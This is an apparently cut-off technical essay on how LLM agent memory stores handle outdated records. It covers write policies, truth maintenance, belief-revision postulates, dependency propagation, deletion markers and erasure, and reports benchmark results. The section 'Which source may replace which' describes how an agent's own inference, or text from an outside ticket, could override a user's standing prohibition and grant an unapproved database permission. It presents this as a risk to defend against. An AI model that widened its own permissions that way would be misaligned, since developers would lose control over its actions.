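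Still, the method can detect changes that nobody announces. If the agent had tried to use Redis several times between 1 and 10 June, the failures would have cast doubt on D1 days before the notice arrived. But a temporary outage produces the same failures, and three in one hour could retire a good decision. In a project like the web shop, repeated failures should only change a record's status to "needs verification", and somebody who knows the cause should make any replacement.

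### What repeated rewriting does

Rewriting in place leaves a single current note, which is useful when space is short. But each rewrite starts from the previous one, so mistakes accumulate.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that distil lessons from past tasks and keep revising them. Its clearest test used 19 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI family that GPT-5.4 solved without any memory. The model received the correct solution to each puzzle and revised its notes after every one. Using these notes, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the body gives it as the accuracy.) When the model wrote its notes in one pass over all the puzzles, accuracy stayed at 100%. The model had the correct solutions both times, so the loss came from the repeated revision.

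Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved may inflate the starting score. In ten repeated runs on 33 puzzles, which give a steadier estimate, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of revision.

Zhang and colleagues then restricted what the model could do when it updated its notes, which amounts to a comparison of write policies:

| What an update could do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
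|---|---|
| Edit existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with earlier notes visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with earlier notes hidden | 70.0% |
| Write no notes and keep the raw attempts | 76.6% |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, forbidding edits gained 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier notes from the model while it wrote gained another 20. Old notes evidently affect new ones even when the model can't change the old text, so it is less clear that in-place rewriting is the most damaging single component, as they claim. Allowing deletion gained 14 points over adding alone, which fits the view that a store should take bad records out of use, whether by deleting or closing them.

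More capable models have this problem too. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. With full control over its own memory, it peaked at 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still better than without memory.

These experiments concern general lessons about solving tasks, and a one-sentence decision like D1 has less detail to lose. The danger for project records is losing the reasons and conditions attached to them. Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting tends to remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. In the web shop, a rewrite could shorten "login sessions exceed the 4 KB cookie limit" to "cookies don't work here", and the agent would then avoid cookies even for a ten-byte language setting.

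In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) tested rewriting notes under a tight space limit, using 78 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. Each question was about a fact that changed during the conversation. In one condition, the model had the relevant sessions in full. In the other, it read one session at a time, rewrote a note of at most 300 characters after each, and answered from the note alone.

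| Model | Full sessions | 300-character note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

To test whether the 300-character limit was simply too small, Patel lengthened the histories from about 2 sessions to about 48. With the limit still at 300 characters, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28%. Raising the limit in proportion to the histories, to about 7,150 characters, left accuracy at 28%, because the larger note corrected four answers and made four others wrong. With only 25 questions, this doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but the extra space plainly didn't solve the problem.

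The study has no matching questions about facts that stayed the same, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from facts being replaced. In one failure, the model should have answered that Rachel had moved to the suburbs, but it had no information about Rachel at all. That is ordinary forgetting, and a system that kept the old sessions could recover from it.

Patel also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, by reinforcement learning on 2,000 artificial conversations, rewarding it for answering with the current value. The model then answered 13 of the 78 real questions correctly (16.7%), up from 7 (9.0%). Patel ran the training only once and does not claim that the gain is statistically significant. The result suggests that models can learn to handle updates better, but 16.7% is far too low to rely on.

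### How Mem0 changed its policy

Mem0 has tried two of these policies in turn. As Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, described it, the system used one model call to extract facts from each new exchange, with a summary of the conversation and the ten previous messages for background. It then retrieved the ten most similar memories for each fact and let a model choose one of four operations:

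- ADD stores the fact as a new memory.
- UPDATE adds complementary information to an existing memory.
- DELETE removes a memory that the new fact contradicts.
- NOOP changes nothing.

On 10 June, a model that detected the conflict would have chosen DELETE for D1, which would also have removed the reason for the old login code. A variant of Mem0 that stored facts as a graph avoided this loss by marking outdated relationships as invalid. Chhikara and colleagues explain that this lets the system reason about the past.

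The current version works differently. Mem0's *Platform*, a migration guide for developers, describes a write step whose only operation is ADD, so "nothing is overwritten or deleted". If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both facts stay in the store, and the retrieval ranking is supposed to put the current one higher. *Mem0* (2026), a code review by an outside developer, confirmed in May 2026 that the open-source version also writes this way. The old prompt with its four choices was still in the code, but the normal write path didn't call it. Applications can still update or delete a memory explicitly.

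Mem0 says in *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) that it made the change because reconciling new facts with old ones was slow, and because overwriting or deleting facts sometimes destroyed information that mattered later. It reports that its score on LongMemEval's questions about changed facts rose from 79.5 to 93.6. These are the company's own figures for its hosted product, and they don't show how much the new write policy contributed, because the same release also changed the retrieval method.

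On BEAM, a benchmark with histories of 1 million and 10 million tokens, the new version scored much lower on resolving contradictions (35.7 and 32.5) than on following preferences (88.3 and 90.4). Adding new entries without closing old ones leaves contradictions in the store, and the model has to resolve them when it answers.

If a system adds a new record without closing the old one, a filter like the one Shen and colleagues tested has no mark to read. In the open-source code the reviewer examined, the default write path only inserts records, so an application has to mark D1 itself to have it filtered out.

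### Changes that nobody states

Models handle explicit updates well. Frontier models scored 100% when Patel gave them artificial histories with statements of the form "X is now Y" and left the whole history in view. But evidence of a real change is often indirect.

*STALE*, the benchmark of 400 scenarios mentioned earlier, gives a formal definition of such an implicit conflict. Let $m_o$ be an old message that supports a belief $v_o(a)$ about some attribute $a$ of the user, such as where the user lives. Let $m_n$ be a new message and $K$ general knowledge about the world. The first condition is

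$$m_n \models_K \neg v_o(a)$$

which means that the new message, combined with world knowledge, implies that the old belief is false. The second condition is that no message after $m_o$, including $m_n$ itself, explicitly negates or corrects the belief.

There are two types of conflict. In a *co-referential* conflict, both messages are about the same attribute, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a *propagated* conflict, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another, as when a user who cycles to work every day mentions a broken leg. The conflict between the provider's notice and D1 is also propagated.

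The word "implies" is too strong for some of the examples. A broken leg heals, so the belief about cycling may well become true again. Another example infers that a user has left Portland from a remark about dry heat and a scorpion in a boot, but the user could be on a long holiday. A careful system would treat such evidence as a reason to check the old record rather than replace it outright.

Each scenario comes with three questions, for a total of 1,200. One asks directly whether the old belief still holds. Another assumes that it does, as in a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The last is an ordinary request whose answer depends on the change, such as a request for a commuting plan for the week. The researchers placed the two relevant conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens, and had a model grade the answers. Its grades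 agreed with human judgements 95.8% of the time.

In this table, the first number in each pair is the percentage for co-referential conflicts and the second for propagated ones.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 / 25 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
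| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17 / 3.5 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| LiCoMemory | 15.5 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 22.5 / 4 | 7.6 |
| Zep | 10 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 19 / 3 | 6.0 |
| A-Mem | 13.5 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 7.5 / 1.5 | 5.1 |
| CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

The first five rows are plain models that read the history directly. Four other plain models scored between 2.6% and 14.6%, and the best plain model reached 55.2%. The newest models tested date from February and March 2026, and newer ones have come out since, so these scores may understate what current models can do.

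Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of co-referential changes when asked directly, but resisted only 30% of questions that assumed the old state. This is a serious weakness for a project agent because developers' requests often contain assumptions. For example, "Lengthen the timeout in the Redis configuration" assumes that D1 still holds.

LightMem and the four systems below it are memory systems running on GPT-4o mini. Only LightMem beat GPT-4o mini used alone. The comparison slightly favours the plain model, because the researchers had to remove some unrelated conversations to fit the history into its context window.

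LightMem's write step finds outdated memories moderately well but rarely classifies them as needing an update. When the new message arrived, the three closest memories included the old one in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old memories for an update. Later, even when LightMem retrieved the new evidence for a question with a false premise, it answered wrongly 99% of the time.

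CUPMem, in the last row, is a prototype that the same team built to move this judgement into the write step. It sorts memories into a fixed scheme of topics and slots, such as health or daily commute. When a message changes one slot, CUPMem also searches other slots that the change might affect, so news of an injury makes it check the commuting record. A model then labels each old memory KEEP, STALE, REPLACE or UNKNOWN. When answering, CUPMem relies only on active memories, treats stale ones as history, and does not assume an old value for a slot marked UNKNOWN.

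With GPT-4o mini as its model, CUPMem scored 68.0%, against 8.7% for GPT-4o mini alone. This strongly supports judging conflicts at write time, at least for a weak model. On ordinary requests, CUPMem scored only 32% and 43%, well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. Detecting that a belief is out of date evidently doesn't ensure that a model plans accordingly. The test also favors CUPMem's design, because each history contains a single change in a predictable area of daily life. The team fixed the topic scheme before the evaluation and built it separately from the benchmark's topic list, but a software project has no such ready-made scheme. CUPMem also cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

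A model that decides at write time whether a conclusion has been replaced must judge before it knows what anyone will ask, and a wrong judgement affects every later answer. A mistake at read time affects only one answer, but the system has to retrieve both records and compare them correctly each time. Closing records reversibly, rather than deleting them as Mem0's model could, limits the damage of a wrong judgement and makes write-time decisions much easier to defend.

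### Which source may replace which

The write policies so far are based on dates, similarity or counts of evidence, not on who made a statement. Mem0 now stores facts generated by the agent "with equal weight", so that a message like "I've booked your flight" isn't lost. This is sensible for bookings but risky for rules that the agent generates.

Suppose a developer approves the new table that D2 requires in the production database, and the agent summarizes this as "The developer approves changes to the production database". This note is newer than C1 and about the same subject, so a last-write-wins rule would replace C1 with it. The agent would then treat the approval of one table as a standing permission that nobody gave.

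An agent's inference should not supersede a user's instruction, however confident the agent is. C1 is in force because someone entitled to set it did so, and evidence that the developer would probably agree to a change is not approval. If inferences could replace instructions, the agent could remove its own limits by writing a note, and anyone whose text it reads, such as the writer of a support ticket it summarises, could remove them too. Asking an unnecessary question also does far less harm than making an unapproved change to the database, since the question wastes a minute and the change could destroy customer records.

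People forget to cancel instructions. If a developer said in March that every deployment must run the Redis backup script, that instruction makes no sense after June, but the developer may never withdraw it. The agent should mark the instruction as needing verification, report that it can no longer be carried out, and ask what should replace it. It can do this without deciding on its own that the instruction has lapsed. It should keep obeying a prohibition like C1 until it has an answer.

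Users don't outrank every other source on every subject. If a developer remarks on 12 June that the plan includes Redis, and the provider's account page shows that it doesn't, the account page is better evidence. A workable set of rules for the web shop would be:

| Source of the new record | What it may supersede | What it may only cast doubt on |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction from a person entitled to give it | Earlier instructions and decisions within that person's remit | Facts that somebody has measured |
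| A direct reading, such as a test or the account page | Older facts about the same thing, whoever stated them | Decisions and instructions that rely on those facts |
| A decision by the agent within its remit | Its own earlier decisions, such as D1 | Decisions that people made |
| An inference by the agent | Its own earlier inferences | Anything a person stated or a test measured |
| Text from outside, such as a web page or ticket | Nothing on its own | Facts |

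Under these rules the agent may replace D1 with D2, but it still needs approval before it adds the table. If every record has a source field, the harness can enforce the rules by refusing any write that closes a record the new source isn't allowed to replace. The harness must fill in this field, because it can distinguish user messages from tool outputs. If the model fills it in, it can label a mistaken summary as a user's instruction.

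Sources of equal rank can also disagree. One developer says that login sessions should last 30 days, and a week later another says 7. The later statement may reflect a new team decision, or the second developer may not know about the first statement. The agent should first check whether the two really conflict, since one developer may have meant customers and the other staff. For facts, it should compare when each claim was true, because a price list downloaded today may be a year old. The agent can often settle the matter with a direct test, such as trying to connect to Redis.

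Counting how many records support each side can mislead, because three notes derived from one misread log are only one piece of evidence. A system that counts support as TEPA does would need to trace where the notes came from to detect this. If nothing settles the disagreement, both records should become "needs verification", as with CUPMem's UNKNOWN label, and the agent should leave the current session length unchanged and ask the two developers.

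## Withdrawing what was derived or copied from a conclusion

On 10 June the agent closes D1 and links it to D2, but does not change N1, the April note about session timeouts. N1 is still marked active and still points the agent to the Redis configuration. The change was to the hosting plan, which is two records away from N1.

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such records mislead an agent. In its simulation, an agent publishes software libraries, datasets and other objects, and remembers which ones passed verification. Many sessions later, a user mentions that one item has failed, such as a revoked signing key, without naming the objects that depend on it. When its memory stored facts separately, the agent published 55% of the failing objects one step away from the failed item and 71% of those three or more steps away. The agent's stored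 verdicts on these objects had been true when it recorded them.

### Truth maintenance

Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) gave AI programs a way to withdraw a conclusion when its reasons fail. The system stores each statement with one or more justifications, and each justification lists the statements it relies on. It labels a statement IN if at least one justification holds, and OUT otherwise:

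$$\mathrm{IN}(r) \iff \text{for some justification } J \text{ of } r,\ \mathrm{IN}(p) \text{ for every } p \in J$$

A direct observation has an empty justification, which holds until the program withdraws it. A statement is OUT when the program has no current reason to believe it, though it may still be true.

Here is what happens to the web shop's records when the agent learns F2, that the plan no longer includes Redis:

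| Step | F1, plan includes Redis | D1, login sessions in Redis | N1, timeouts in the Redis configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 10 June | IN, as an observation | IN, because F1 is IN | IN, because D1 is IN |
| The agent accepts F2 and withdraws F1 | OUT | IN | IN |
| The system rechecks D1 | OUT | OUT, since its only justification needs F1 | IN |
| The system rechecks N1 | OUT | OUT | OUT, since its only justification needs D1 |

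Suppose the agent had also read the shop's code in May and recorded T1, which says that a shared settings module takes the timeout from the Redis configuration file, whichever data store holds the login sessions. N1 then has two justifications, D1 and T1, and either is enough. When D1 goes OUT, the system rechecks N1, finds T1 still IN and leaves N1 IN. In this case, editing the Redis configuration in July would work.

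Support can be circular. Suppose the agent writes a project summary based on N1, and a later clean-up lists the summary as another source for N1. Each text now supports the other, so by the rule above both could stay IN after D1 is withdrawn. Doyle's system therefore accepts only support that leads back to something outside the loop.

Decisions don't quite fit this scheme. D1 loses its reason when F1 goes OUT, but it stays in force until somebody replaces it, so an agent's store should label such a decision "needs verification" instead of OUT. Restoring records is riskier than withdrawing them. If the provider brings Redis back and the program makes F1 IN again, the system relabels D1 and N1 as IN too. That is useful for a calculated value, but it also revives D1, which is a decision. A program can safely withdraw a decision's authority automatically, but it shouldn't restore that authority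 automatically.

Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) labels each statement with the sets of assumptions that are enough to support it. If F1 and T1 are the assumptions, D1's label contains one set, {F1}, and N1's contains two, {F1} and {T1}. When F1 fails, the system ignores every set that contains it. D1 then has no support, while N1 still has {T1}. The system can also work out what would hold if Redis came back, without changing what holds now. But the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of assumptions.

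### Postulates for changing beliefs

Truth maintenance is a procedure. The AGM theory of 1985, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, instead sets out conditions that any reasonable change of belief should meet. It represents beliefs as a set $K$ that already contains everything that follows logically from it. The basic postulates for revising $K$ by a new statement $A$ include:

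- *Success*: the new set contains $A$.
- *Inclusion*: the new set contains nothing beyond what follows from $K$ and $A$ together.
- *Vacuity*: if $A$ is consistent with $K$, the revision removes nothing.
- *Consistency*: the new set doesn't contradict itself, unless $A$ does.
- *Extensionality*: logically equivalent statements have the same effect.

The theory also covers contraction, which gives up a belief without adopting another. One of its postulates, *recovery*, requires that removing $A$ and then adding it back restores everything lost with it. With ÷ for removing and + for adding:

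$$K \subseteq (K \div A) + A$$

Without recovery, an operation that threw away every belief in order to remove one would satisfy the other basic postulates for contraction.

Recovery can also bring back too much. Suppose the agent believes that the plan includes Redis, and therefore a data store. It then finds out that it had read another customer's plan, and gives up both beliefs. Later a developer says that the plan does include a data store, meaning Postgres. Recovery requires the agent to believe again that the plan includes Redis, though the developer never mentioned it. This is because $K$ also contained "if the plan includes a data store, it includes Redis", which follows from the old belief about Redis, and recovery requires the agent to keep that conditional.

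Makinson himself called recovery "the only one among the six basic postulates that is open to query", as Park (2026) recounts in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*. Sven Ove Hansson and André Fuhrmann each argued against it in 1991. Hansson's alternative for finite lists of stored beliefs includes *core-retainment*, which allows a belief to be removed only if it helps to imply the one being given up.

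Park's own memory system, Kumiho, stores each memory as an item with a series of unchangeable revisions. A tag points to the current revision, and the tagged revisions make up the agent's beliefs. To replace a belief, Kumiho adds a revision, links it to the old one and moves the tag. To withdraw a belief, it removes the tag or marks the whole item as deprecated.

Park claims that Kumiho satisfies the five revision postulates above, as well as core-retainment and a related postulate called relevance, and that it deliberately rejects recovery. If a revision contains A, B and C, withdrawing A removes the tag from all three, and adding A again brings back only A. To restore B and C, somebody has to move the tag back, which leaves an entry in the history. This suits D1 and N1, which shouldn't return just because Redis does.

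The claim about core-retainment is weaker. The postulate requires that adding B back imply A, but Park concedes in the proof that it does not. B and C disappear only because they share a revision with A, so Kumiho withdraws too much whenever one revision holds several beliefs. Park offers the option of storing one belief per item, which would avoid this.

Park tested the claims with 49 automated scenarios, including ten rapid revisions of one item and a chain of four dependent items. All passed. Park wrote both the software and the tests, and acknowledges that the tests don't measure whether the operations improve an agent's behaviour.

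Passing the consistency test also doesn't ensure that N1 is withdrawn. Park's logic treats every stored statement as independent, so "login sessions are in Postgres" cannot contradict "timeouts are set in the Redis configuration", and N1 could stay in force without violating any of the postulates. Kumiho has a separate operation for finding such records, which follows dependency edges and lists those that may need review. In the one live revision that Park describes in detail, a user's favourite colour changed from blue to black, and no other memory depended on it. A later search still ranked blue (4.70) above black (3.27), and it was left to the agent to prefer the newer record.

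### PACMI: passing a change down the chain

*PACMI* applies truth maintenance to notes in ordinary language. It stores memories in a graph with typed dependency edges. A *supports* edge runs from a record to a claim based on it, and a *used-by* edge runs from a claim to something that makes use of it. Each record has one of four states, in this order:

$$\text{active} < \text{needs verification} < \text{historical only} < \text{superseded}$$

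A later state counts as "stronger", meaning further from current use. When new evidence arrives, PACMI takes these steps:

1. It ranks the old memories by similarity to the evidence and keeps up to six.
2. A model classifies how the evidence relates to each one, as a duplicate, refinement, update, contradiction, compatible earlier state or unrelated.
3. Fixed rules check these labels. A record that rests on another memory can't be a direct target, because the next step deals with it.
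4. From each direct target, a program follows the outgoing edges, nearest records first. A *supports* edge makes the next record "needs verification", and a *used-by* edge makes it "historical only".
5. If several paths reach one record, the strongest state wins. Records that no path reaches stay active.

For the web shop, the closest fit is a *supports* edge from F1 to D1 and a *used-by* edge from D1 to N1. When F2 arrives, the states change as follows:

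| Step | F1 | D1 | N1 | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stores F2 | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| The model classifies F2 as an update of F1 | Superseded | Active | Active | Active |
| The program follows the *supports* edge | Superseded | Needs verification | Active | Active |
| The program follows the *used-by* edge | Superseded | Needs verification | Historical only | Active |

The change reaches N1 even though the provider's notice didn't mention timeouts, and C1, the rule about the production database, stays in force. But PACMI marks N1 "historical only" because of the type of edge, although nobody has checked the note. The rule in step 3 causes another problem when the agent records D2. D1 depends on F1, so D2 can't supersede D1 directly, and D1 would apparently stay at "needs verification". The benchmark doesn't test this, because each case has only one piece of new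 evidence.

#### Retrieval and the premise check

PACMI keeps all records and adjusts their search scores. For questions about the present, it adds 0.12 to active records and 0.04 to those that need verification, and subtracts 0.10 from historical-only records and 0.22 from superseded ones. For questions about the past, it adds 0.04 to active records and those that need verification, and 0.12 to historical-only and superseded ones. It also adds small bonuses for new evidence, recency and a matching subject.

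A strong enough match can overcome these adjustments. Suppose a request about timeouts has a similarity of 0.85 to N1 and 0.50 to D2. N1 scores 0.75, while D2 scores 0.72 with the bonuses for recency and new evidence. N1 still ranks first, but PACMI shows its state to the model.

In PACMI, a model compares the question with the superseded and current facts before answering. If the question assumes a superseded fact, PACMI adds a correction to the prompt. This check would be harder for the request "lengthen the timeout in the Redis configuration", because the request assumes N1, which is historical only, and the list of outdated facts contains only F1.

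#### What the tests found

The benchmark has 100 cases with three questions each, for 300 queries. The questions ask about the current state, assume an outdated fact, or ask about the past. Accuracy was:

| Method | Current state | Outdated assumption | Past | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by similarity | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Rewriting in place | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| CUPMem-style | 0.97 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
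| A-Mem-style | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| PACMI | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| PACMI without propagation | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| PACMI without the premise check | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

PACMI made 3 errors and the best baseline made 29, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. In-place rewriting scored only 0.42 on historical questions because it had overwritten the old values. In one case it changed a user's profession from accountant to data scientist, and the model could no longer identify the user's earlier profession.

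The evidence for propagation is much weaker. Without propagation, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Most of PACMI's improvement came from the premise check, and without that check it scored below the A-Mem-style baseline. The check adds up to one model call per question, and PACMI used 400 auxiliary calls in total, compared with 100 for that baseline.

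The test may understate the value of propagation because it is small. Each case has only six prior memories, and PACMI gives the model five entries, so the model saw the new evidence 98.7% of the time and could often work out the consequences itself. It would not have that advantage with a project store of thousands of notes. The test also favours PACMI because people supplied the dependency edges by hand, and because the judge was the same model that wrote the answers and may have preferred its own style.

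PACMI also has no way to keep a record current on the basis of independent support. If D1 and T1 independently support N1, the path from D1 still makes N1 "historical only", and T1 has no effect because the strongest state takes precedence. The benchmark contains no such case, since every record downstream of the change is supposed to lose its current status.

### Withdrawing too little or too much

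*Under-invalidation* leaves a record in force after its basis is gone, as with N1 in the original story. *Over-invalidation* withdraws a record that still has support, as PACMI would do with N1 once T1 supports it. Under-invalidation is usually harder to notice because the agent carries on as before. Over-invalidation causes extra checks and may lose knowledge that nobody records again.

To avoid both, a record has to show whether its sources are alternatives or all necessary. A plain list of sources can't do this, but a list of groups can:

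```python
N1.based_on = [[D1], [T1]]   # either source is enough
N1.based_on = [[D1, T1]]     # N1 needs both

def pass_on(withdrawn):
    queue = [withdrawn]
    while queue:
        source = queue.pop(0)
        for r in dependents(source):
            supported = any(all(p.status == "active" for p in group)
                            for group in r.based_on)
            if r.status == "active" and not supported:
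                r.status = "needs verification"
                queue.append(r)
```

The harness runs this after closing D1. It assumes the links contain no loops, so a real system would first have to discard circular support.

Choudhary (2026) tested such groups in *Keep Your Receipts*. A model built a graph from 300 cancer-research abstracts, 61 of them from papers later retracted. For each item it added, the model also listed alternative sets of evidence, each supposedly enough on its own to support the item. To check these lists, Choudhary removed the retracted evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion.

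The lists were fairly reliable for narrow claims, such as that two names refer to the same protein. They agreed with the recheck in 68% of cases after the retractions, and in 85% in a second test that removed every statement of one type, though these percentages come from only 21 and 29 items. In one case, the model had treated MAPK and ERK as the same thing. One source for that claim was retracted, but another still stood, and all five rechecks supported keeping the claim. When the lists were wrong, they kept a claim more often than they dropped one.

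#### Who writes the edges

Many stores have no support links to follow. *Grounded Continuation* (2026), which compares published designs, lists neither these links nor a way to trace the effects of a withdrawal for Mem0, A-Mem or Zep.

Wang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on PACMI, have a model write the edges in their system, Tether. The model records each verdict with the exact versions the verdict relies on, while those versions are still in the conversation. When the agent later retrieves the verdict, a program follows the edges through the whole store. If anything upstream has failed or has a newer version, the agent sees the verdict as unsettled and can recheck it.

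With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the objects whose failure originated upstream, compared with 62% using the same memory without edges. It made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Clearing every stored verdict after any failure was just as safe, but required 32% more checks than Tether.

These results depend on all the edges being recorded. When users stated a dependency two sessions after the verification, Tether's rate rose to 22.1%. Across the tests that varied this timing, the agent published 1 of 370 failing objects whose edges were all present, but 40 of 81 with an edge missing. Weaker models also missed edges and failure notices, and with one of them the rate was 30%. The web shop has the harder kind of timing, since D1 dates from March and N1 from April. A model writing N1 can record the link only if D1 is in its context.

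Wang and colleagues also tried storing the withdrawals instead of computing them at each read. The rate rose to 2.0%, because models that later updated the store treated the changed values as if somebody had stated them. A harness that stores "needs verification" should therefore record that a program set the value and why.

The harness could instead link each new record to everything in the context when the agent wrote it. This "read set" is easy to collect, but *MemShift* (2026) finds that it only approximates what the record depends on. If C1 happened to be in the context in April, N1 would gain a false dependency on it. Similarity of subject is no better a test of dependence. In an example from *TRACE*, a later conversation about trains doesn't invalidate an existing itinerary, but a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old destination.

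The agent also has to carry unfinished checks over to the next session. If it marks N1 for verification and the session ends before the check is done, the next review should begin with N1 as well as any new changes. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) includes both checks that failed earlier and sources that have just changed in its rule for what to revise. It also warns that strict validation can hold back useful updates whose support nobody has yet certified.

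### Summaries, indexes and other copies

Copies need links to their sources as well. Suppose a May project summary reads: "Login sessions are in Redis. Never change the production database without approval." When D1 is withdrawn, only the first sentence should be removed. One list of sources for the whole summary doesn't show which sentence depends on D1.

Choudhary found this problem in practice. The lists of evidence for whole summaries agreed with the recheck only 33% and 36% of the time, and every error kept a summary that the model would no longer have written. The model had named evidence for individual sentences, but the system treated each set as enough for the whole summary. With one list per sentence, agreement rose to 100% and 88%. The system could then keep 33 of 35 affected summaries by deleting only the unsupported sentences. But the summaries became choppier, with sentences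 averaging 7 words instead of 16, so readers may like them less.

Deleting only the facts taken directly from the retracted papers slightly reduced the share of searches that returned an invalid item, from 32.2% to 28.0%. Using the lists of evidence lowered it to 0.8%, or to 0.4% when every affected summary was also deleted.

It makes more sense to rewrite only the affected summaries than to rebuild the whole graph from the remaining sources, because a model doesn't build the same graph twice. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items and had no summary in common, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248 items. A rebuild would therefore replace many good records for no reason, and comparing the old and new graphs wouldn't show which changes the retractions had caused.

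A search index also holds an embedding of D1 and often its text, so changing D1's status in the main table may not affect the search results. The harness can update the index at the same time, or look up each result's current status before passing it to the model. The lookup is safer because an index update can fail or arrive late.

Other agents may have copies too. Suppose the agent that writes the shop's help pages copied N1 into its own notes in May. That agent can check the original before using its copy, or the first store can send it a notice of withdrawal, but both methods work only if it kept N1's identifier along with the text.

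Old transcripts can bring D1 back even after the agent has closed it everywhere else. In July, an overnight process searches past sessions for useful facts. It finds the March conversation and writes a new record, "Login sessions are in Redis", dated July. Under a last-write-wins rule, this record could replace D2.

To prevent this, the process has to give the record the date of the original statement, not the date of extraction. It must also compare the new record with withdrawn records as well as active ones. It would then find that the new record duplicates D1, add the transcript to D1 as another source and leave D1 closed. If somebody had deleted D1, the process would have nothing to match the new record against.

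### Why a deletion needs a marker

Replicated databases have the same problem. Apache Cassandra keeps copies of each row on several servers, some of which may be offline when a user deletes it. The servers that receive the deletion write a *tombstone*, a marker with the time of the deletion. They keep the tombstone for at least ten days by default.

Suppose servers A and B record a deletion as a tombstone while server C is offline. If C returns three days later, a repair process finds that the tombstone is newer than C's row, so C deletes the row too. If C returns after fifteen days, A and B may already have purged both the row and the tombstone. The repair process then finds the row only on C. This looks the same as a row that A and B never received, so the process copies it back to both. Cassandra's operators therefore have to complete repairs before the tombstones expire.

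In an agent's store, the old transcript corresponds to server C. It may come back after ten days or two years, so giving the marker a fixed expiry date is unsafe. The marker has to last as long as any transcript, backup or other agent's copy that could bring the record back. This is easy for an ordinary decision like D1, because the withdrawn record itself serves as the marker.

A marker must not block new decisions such as D3, the autumn return to Redis, which was made after D1 was withdrawn. A statement extracted in July from the March transcript still dates from March. Cassandra similarly compares the time of a write with the time of the tombstone, so a later write survives.

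### When the text itself must go

Suppose a customer asks the shop to erase her address. The agent took the address from a support conversation, and it also appears in a weekly summary, the search index and a delivery agent's notes.

The agent should find the copies before it deletes the original, because the original's links lead to them. A workable order is:

1. Follow the dependency edges from the address and list every derived record, including withdrawn ones.
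2. Search for copies without edges, by text and by customer.
3. Delete the address from the records, the index, any caches and the original conversation. Delete the affected summaries and rewrite them from what is left.
4. Send the request to other agents that received the address, and wait for them to confirm.
5. Leave a marker, and add it to a list that the harness applies again whenever it restores a backup.

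Here, independent support is not a reason to keep a record. If the address also appears on an order form, it is more likely to be correct, but it still has to be withdrawn. A record can also reveal the address without repeating it, for example by describing the only house beside a particular bridge. A text search would miss such records, but edges help to find them. According to *MemShift*, revoking consent over derived records requires the full set of dependencies.

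In an erasure, deleting too much does less harm than leaving a copy behind. In one of Choudhary's tests, deleting every item with any link to the removed sources left no invalid items in the search results and lowered recall, the share of valid results that the search still found, by at most 1.6 percentage points. But the rechecks in that study only tested whether the model would still produce an item, and a model can do so from its training even when no remaining source supports the item. Choudhary therefore warns that the method can't establish that an erasure is complete. A person would have to compare the surviving items with their sources, which the study didn't do.

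The marker also has to work without the erased text. A plain hash, a short code computed from the address, is a poor substitute because someone could hash likely addresses until one matched. The marker can instead identify the conversation and message that contained the address. If an old backup restores that message, the extraction process skips it and the harness deletes it again.

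## Retrieving old records without acting on them

D1 stays in the store after 10 June so that the agent can explain the old login code. An ordinary search can still find it, so the harness has to control whether D1 reaches the model and in what form.

### Why a search finds the old record

D1 ("Keep login sessions in Redis") and D2 ("Keep login sessions in Postgres") differ by one word, so their embeddings are very similar, and neither embedding shows which decision is in force.

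A search may even favor the old record. Developers who worked with Redis for three months keep using the word, and it appears throughout the old code. A request such as "The staff page can't reach Redis for its login sessions" is closer to D1 than to D2, whether the search compares meanings or words. Old conclusions have also had more time to be repeated in other records. In June, N1 and the May project summary repeat D1's conclusion, but no other record repeats D2's.

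### Filter, penalty or label

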